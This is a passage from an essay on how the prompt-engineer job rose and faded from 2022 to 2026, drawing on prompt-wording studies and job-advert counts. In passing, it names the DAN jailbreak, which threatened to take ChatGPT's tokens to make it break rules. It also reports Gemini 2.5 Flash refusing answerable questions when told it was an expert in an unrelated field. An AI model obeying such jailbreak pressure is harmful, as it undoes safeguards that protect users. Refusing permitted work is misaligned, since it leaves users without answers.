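In most tests the models had between 4 and 256 solved examples to learn from, and they learned just as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with the sensible questions. If they followed instructions as people do, they should have done much better with the sensible templates. The misleading questions gave mixed results, and leaving out the extra words usually made results much worse. The pattern held for models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

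T0++, a model trained on hundreds of written prompts, scored 78% without any solved examples when the template asked whether the text was grammatical. It scored the same with a proper question. If it had been judging grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%, because all the statements were grammatical. Across all the templates, though, T0++ did significantly better with the sensible ones.

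Harwell noted that the experiment didn't include the newest models, which Webson and Pavlick had left out on purpose. They used the original GPT-3 rather than OpenAI's new "Instruct Series" because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the newer models' training data, which might have included the task being tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it excluded the kind of model that Goodside soon became known for using. The objection has limited force, however, because the experiment did include T0++, which had also been trained to follow instructions.

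The solved examples are a bigger limitation. Once GPT-3 has seen 16 pairs with the right answers, an instruction adds little. With no examples, the original GPT-3 did barely better than chance, so a good instruction had hardly any performance to improve. Goodside's page of steps, by contrast, relied on a model that could act on instructions.

Some of the paper's less famous results favour the prompt engineers. Small details that would hardly matter to a person greatly affected the models' performance. Reversing the answer words, so that "no" meant yes, lowered one model's score by 22.2 percentage points after 32 examples. GPT-3 sometimes preferred "yes" to "no" but "No" to "Yes". Without examples, Webson and Pavlick could match OpenAI's published score for GPT-3 only by copying OpenAI's exact prompt, and every other prompt they tried did no better than chance. These results undercut the idea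 that a prompt works like clear instructions to a colleague, but they also suggest that testing many versions of a prompt is useful work.

Webson, Loo and colleagues later tested the assumption about people as well, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). They gave similar prompts to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The first paper had called it hard to imagine that a person would score 72% when the only "instruction" was a complaint about Middle English inflections. People scored 79%, though on pairs that the researchers had chosen to be easy. Without a usable instruction, they defaulted to the obvious task, much as the models did.

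When given misleading questions, people answered them as written, while most models carried on with the original task. GPT-4 responded most like people, although its results varied widely between prompts. This suggests that the meaning of a prompt had begun to matter more as models improved, as Altman and Mollick would have predicted.

### Search specialists, typists and priests

Steinert-Threlkeld compared prompt engineers to the "search specialists" of Google's early days, who advertised secret techniques and became almost entirely obsolete as the public took up searching. Warzel made the same comparison but attributed the specialists' decline to Google getting better at handling clumsy queries. Enthusiasts used the comparison too, because it suggests that prompting can be a valuable skill even if it doesn't last as a profession. Axios reported that they expected prompting to become valuable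 for every internet user, as googling had in the 2000s.

Mollick clearly thought prompting was worth teaching. He asked his students to write a short paper using only AI, and found that simple requests produced vapid essays. The best work came from students who kept asking the model to correct particular details, swap sentences and cut useless phrases. But he told Harwell, "There's an attempt to make a tech priesthood out of this," and doubted that a job built on "hoarded incantations" would survive once the AI itself could help people use it.

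That charge fits the sellers on PromptBase, who needed to keep their prompts secret to make money, but not Goodside, who got his job by publishing his as fast as he found them.

Goodside had never expected prompting to be reserved for a few specialists. He used to compare it to typing, because people could once get a job by knowing how to type, but now everyone types and nobody is called a typist. Andrew Mayne, who had done the work before him, at OpenAI, also said that "prompt engineer" was starting to sound as antiquated as "typist", in a remark quoted by Marketoonist. By 2024 Goodside wondered whether even this comparison was too generous, because many of the tricks from 2022 were no longer necessary for anyone.

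Harwell's article ends with a modest forecast from Goodside, which readers could easily have mistaken for a defence of his job. When Goodside said "That's not going away", he was talking about a language that people can reason about and machines can follow, which can last without anyone earning a living as a specialist in it.

Knowledge engineering was a gloomier precedent. Smart People I Know's *No, prompt engineering is not going to become a hot job* (2023) draws on its writer's work in AI in the late twentieth century, when "knowledge engineer" was the coming job. Knowledge engineers turned experts' knowledge into rules that a computer program could use to make decisions. Then came an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. Typists lost their title because everybody learned to type, but very few people ever learned knowledge engineering, so its decline shows that a new job can also disappear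 because the technology behind it goes out of fashion.

Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, thought that employers were looking for the wrong skill. His article "AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future" appeared in Harvard Business Review on June 6, 2023, and he has since argued for an alternative, "problem formulation", in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. For example, if a company's sales fall, someone has to find out whether the cause is a new competitor, a change in taste or a fault in the product before asking an AI for help, because even a perfectly worded request for an advertising campaign is useless if the product is broken. Acar also recommends splitting a large problem into smaller ones, viewing it from another angle, and setting limits such as a budget or an audience.

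The contrast with prompt engineering is less sharp than Acar makes it. In a January 2023 remark that Willison (2023) posted on his blog, Goodside divided prompt engineering into "prompt programming" (writing clear instructions) and "context engineering" (choosing what information the model needs). Only the first is about wording. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that people most often forget to break a task into simpler pieces, a step that is also on Acar's list.

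But Acar's argument seriously weakens the case for a separate profession. Someone who knows the business is best placed to work out why sales have fallen, and can learn enough prompting along the way. Mishcon de Reya had apparently reached the same conclusion by February 2023, when it advertised for a prompt engineer who understood the law.

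## What became of the job by 2026

Public interest in the job peaked about two months after Harwell's article. In January 2023, two of every million US searches on the job site Indeed were for prompt engineering roles. The rate reached 144 per million in April 2023 and had settled at 20 to 30 per million two years later. Indeed gave these figures to The Wall Street Journal in April 2025, and *Prompt Engineering Jobs Are Obsolete in 2025* (Morgan, 2025) repeated them.

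These figures count people looking for the job, not employers offering it. Curiosity was bound to surge while newspapers were publicizing salaries of $335,000, and it would have faded even if hiring had held steady. People Matters' *Why the 'prompt artist' profession is not as long-lived* used the same figures to argue that interest had "collapsed", which is true only compared with the peak, since the 2025 level was still at least ten times that of January 2023.

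An Indeed executive also told The Wall Street Journal that vacancies were now minimal. Yet Erin Davis (2025) reported in *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI* that about 3,000 jobs on Indeed had "prompt engineer" in the title or description. They can both be right, because many employers mention the skill when advertising for another job, such as AI engineer. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore that prompt engineering was a good skill to have, "but it's not an entire title". According to TechSpot, she saw employers including it in roles such as machine learning engineer.

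The other much-repeated figure comes from Microsoft. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* compared demand for prompt engineers to demand for zeppelin pilots. It cited a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which prompt engineer ranked second from last among new roles that companies were considering adding. This ranking is hard to check because Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) lists only the top ten roles. One reader complained in a comment on Morgan's article that they had looked for the ranking for a master's thesis and couldn't find it.

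The ranking is probably based on far fewer than 31,000 answers, since Microsoft says its hiring figures come from leaders and managers, and only 9,037 leaders took part. The top ten roles also span a narrow range, from 32% for AI trainer to 27% for chief AI officer. Prompt engineer can't have scored above 27%, but many companies might still have been interested in a role near the bottom of the list.

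That same April, Altman called this new kind of job "near and dear to his heart", Fore reports. The fact that the job was new doesn't show how many people had it.

### Seventy-two advertisements

The most careful count of vacancies is in Vu and Oppenlaender's *Prompt Engineer*, a study from the University of Oulu in Finland. On April 7, 2025, they searched LinkedIn for five exact job titles and collected the advertisements from 60 countries with strong technology sectors. Companies often post one job in several places with small changes, so Vu and Oppenlaender compared the wording of the advertisements and kept one from each group of near-copies.

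| Job title | Advertisements on LinkedIn, April 7, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data engineer | 8,272 |
| Data analyst | 6,782 |
| Data scientist | 5,524 |
| Machine learning engineer | 1,958 |
| Prompt engineer | 72 |

Vu and Oppenlaender give the total as 20,662, which makes the prompt engineers' share 0.35%. The five counts add up to 22,608, which fits better with their statement that removing duplicates cut the original 34,010 records by about a third. The error hardly matters, because the larger total only lowers the share to 0.32%. The share also depends heavily on which jobs are included in the comparison, and adding software engineers would have shrunk it without changing the number of prompt engineering vacancies. The count itself is more informative, since 72 openings in 60 countries is little more than one per country.

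Vu and Oppenlaender argue that conditions for the job were never likely to be better than in April 2025. By then many professionals relied on language models daily but still wrote most prompts by hand. AI agents, which carry out long tasks and write some of their own prompts, came into everyday use only late that year. If employers weren't creating dedicated posts even in April, they must have seen prompting as a skill for people they already employed.

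That is a good argument about what employers wanted in April 2025. But Vu and Oppenlaender have no earlier snapshot, so it doesn't justify calling the 72 advertisements a "likely peak". Demand could easily have peaked in 2023, when the models were harder to use and fewer people knew how.

The closest thing to an earlier snapshot is a SiliconANGLE columnist's quick search in July 2023, which found 282 openings on LinkedIn and 13 on Indeed. The drop from 282 to 72 does not establish a trend, because most of the 282 came from one recruiter, Crossover, and Vu and Oppenlaender would have merged any that were nearly identical.

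Vu and Oppenlaender also had a language model extract the skills from each advertisement. In the 72 advertisements for prompt engineers, it listed Python 33 times and variants such as "Python programming" another ten. Allowing for some double counting, about half of these employers seem to have wanted Python, so "No coding required" would have been wrong about a large share of the jobs in 2025 too.

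The phrase "prompt engineering" appeared 47 times in the advertisements for prompt engineers and 285 times in those for the other four jobs. Most of the demand for the skill therefore lay outside the job, as Shrivastava said. But 285 mentions in more than 20,000 advertisements is little more than one per hundred advertisements. Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a skill useful in many professions and not a profession of its own. Their numbers are much better evidence that it is not a separate profession than that it is useful in many others.

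The titles they searched for may be part of the explanation. They left out "AI engineer" because employers use it for several different jobs. This makes sense in a comparison of skills, but it excludes the title that may have come to cover most of the work. An exact-title search on one site also misses companies that wanted a prompt engineer but called the job something else.

Their claim that prompt engineers need unusually strong testing skills is weaker. It rests on a group of skills labelled "Agile & Testing", which made up 18.7% of the technical skills in the dedicated advertisements. The largest item in that group by far was the phrase "prompt engineering" itself, which their software had sorted there. A/B testing, which compares two versions of something, came up three times.

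### Where the work went

Goodside had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, saying that prompt engineering hadn't become the job of the future people had predicted and that demand came mostly from AI companies, especially for preparing training data. Korn Ferry, a recruitment and consulting firm, also noted that language model developers still employed prompt engineers, while many other firms were moving theirs into different AI roles.

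In July 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, also advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" at £65,000 to £135,000. Vu and Oppenlaender describe the work as drawing out advanced systems' capabilities and improving agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Safety testers need to prompt well because a badly prompted model may seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

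Ordinary users had less and less need for prompt engineering. Goodside told Interconnects that ChatGPT had changed it more than anything else had, making it far easier. He added that when a technique is worth applying to every prompt, developers build it into the product.

"Think step by step", one of the techniques in Harwell's article, became bad advice for some models in under two years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and Goodside pointed out that adding the phrase often made it perform worse. He speculated that the phrase might work like an auditor's order to document everything, which makes people stick to whatever they can most easily justify.

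The work that remained for businesses looked a lot like software development. On The Cognitive Revolution, Goodside recommended starting with a plain instruction, adding worked examples until no more would fit, and then having a program choose the most relevant examples for each request. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, comes last because it costs the most. The long, expensive prompt from the earlier steps can produce the good answers used for fine-tuning.

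Goodside thought people neglected the examples most. Before a model can learn from them, someone has to work out what realistic requests look like and which borderline cases could break the system. Data scientists are familiar with this work, so it makes sense for a company to give it to one. It also made for duller posts than his experiments with GPT-3, which he gave as one reason he had gone quiet online: "nobody really wants to do code review on x.com".

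### Politeness, threats and expert personas

Mollick had doubted in 2023 that the job would last. In 2025 he and colleagues at Wharton tested popular prompting tricks, mainly on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65% on it.

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times with each wording. One prompt began with "Please" and another with "I order you". On individual questions, the choice between them changed GPT-4o's accuracy by as much as 60 percentage points. Accuracy was sometimes higher with "Please" and sometimes lower, and the differences cancelled out over the whole set.

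This probably explains a lot of the prompting advice that circulated online. Someone who tries both wordings on one question may see a dramatic improvement and post a screenshot. The improvement is real, but the same wording is just as likely to make the answer to the next question worse.

The repeated trials also showed how unreliable the models were. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) includes a strict standard under which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly all 100 times. By that standard, GPT-4o beat random guessing by 5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the requirement was 90 correct answers out of 100, its lead was 11 points. Telling the models how to format their answers did help, and performance fell when the researchers removed that instruction.

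Threats and bribes worked no better than politeness. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither had a meaningful effect on difficult benchmarks. Performance on some individual questions again changed greatly, but there was no reliable way to predict which ones. The DAN prompt threatened to take away ChatGPT's tokens for a different purpose, to make it break rules, but the result gives little reason to copy the technique.

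Expert personas were a more serious technique to test, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all recommended them. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models on GPQA Diamond and on 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from a second test, MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times under each of twelve conditions. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law. Others told it it was a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

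No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which Basil and colleagues attributed to a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas modestly raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score (by about 9 points for the engineer) but produced no significant gain in the other five models. Mismatched personas could also hurt performance. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually citing a lack of expertise.

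These results are strong evidence against pasting stock phrases into every prompt, but much weaker evidence against prompt engineering as employers had practised it. A multiple-choice question already contains all the information a model needs and allows only a few answers, whereas a prompt engineer at a hospital or law firm has to supply the information and decide what a usable answer looks like. Lennart Meincke, who worked on all three studies, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas were "still immensely useful" for shaping the style of a response. Basil and colleagues still recommend testing several prompts for a particular task. The tests used only models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

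### Prompting in 2026

Vu and Oppenlaender expect the spread of agents to have reduced the number of dedicated posts since their count, though they leave confirming this to later snapshots. Anthropic's publications about its own products point the same way. In July 2026, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that Anthropic had cut more than 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer places before anything the user types.

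The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in its code by default, and never more than one short line. This stopped older models from writing bad comments, but it was wrong for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells Claude to match the style of the surrounding code and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement.

Anthropic also stopped giving its newest models examples of how to use their tools, because the examples kept them from trying other approaches. Two years earlier, Goodside had recommended adding examples until no more would fit. Anthropic now prefers to design tools whose use is obvious. If a to-do list accepts only the statuses "pending", "in progress" and "completed", Claude can work out how to use it. Somebody still has to make these design choices. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the article, is a "member of technical staff", the same title OpenAI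 gave Mayne.

Boris Cherny, the creator and head of Claude Code, was blunter in an interview with Y Combinator that July. In the passages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, he said that "like a year ago" prompt engineer had been one of the most popular job openings. The 72 advertisements on LinkedIn suggest that he was off by a couple of years, or that the job was never that popular. Cherny thought the skill now lay in giving Claude a task that seemed slightly too hard, along with a way to check its own work.

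Cherny gave the example of asking Claude to rewrite its desktop app in Swift, Apple's programming language. He told it to run the old version, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and keep going until it had finished. He said people look for "one weird trick" and that none exists.

Cherny has an obvious interest in presenting Claude Code as easy to use, but his advice fits the Wharton results and Anthropic's own tests. It also leaves more for a skilled person to do than the headline implies. The pixel comparison gave Claude a clear test of success, and choosing a good test is the part Willison had called hard in 2024. Earlier in the year, Cherny had explained why Anthropic was still hiring developers: "Someone has to prompt the Claudes" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He listed this among an engineer's duties, alongside talking to customers and deciding what to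 build next.

Goodside has left Scale. His X profile lists both Scale and Google DeepMind as former employers, so he appears to have moved from a company that supplied model developers to one of those developers.
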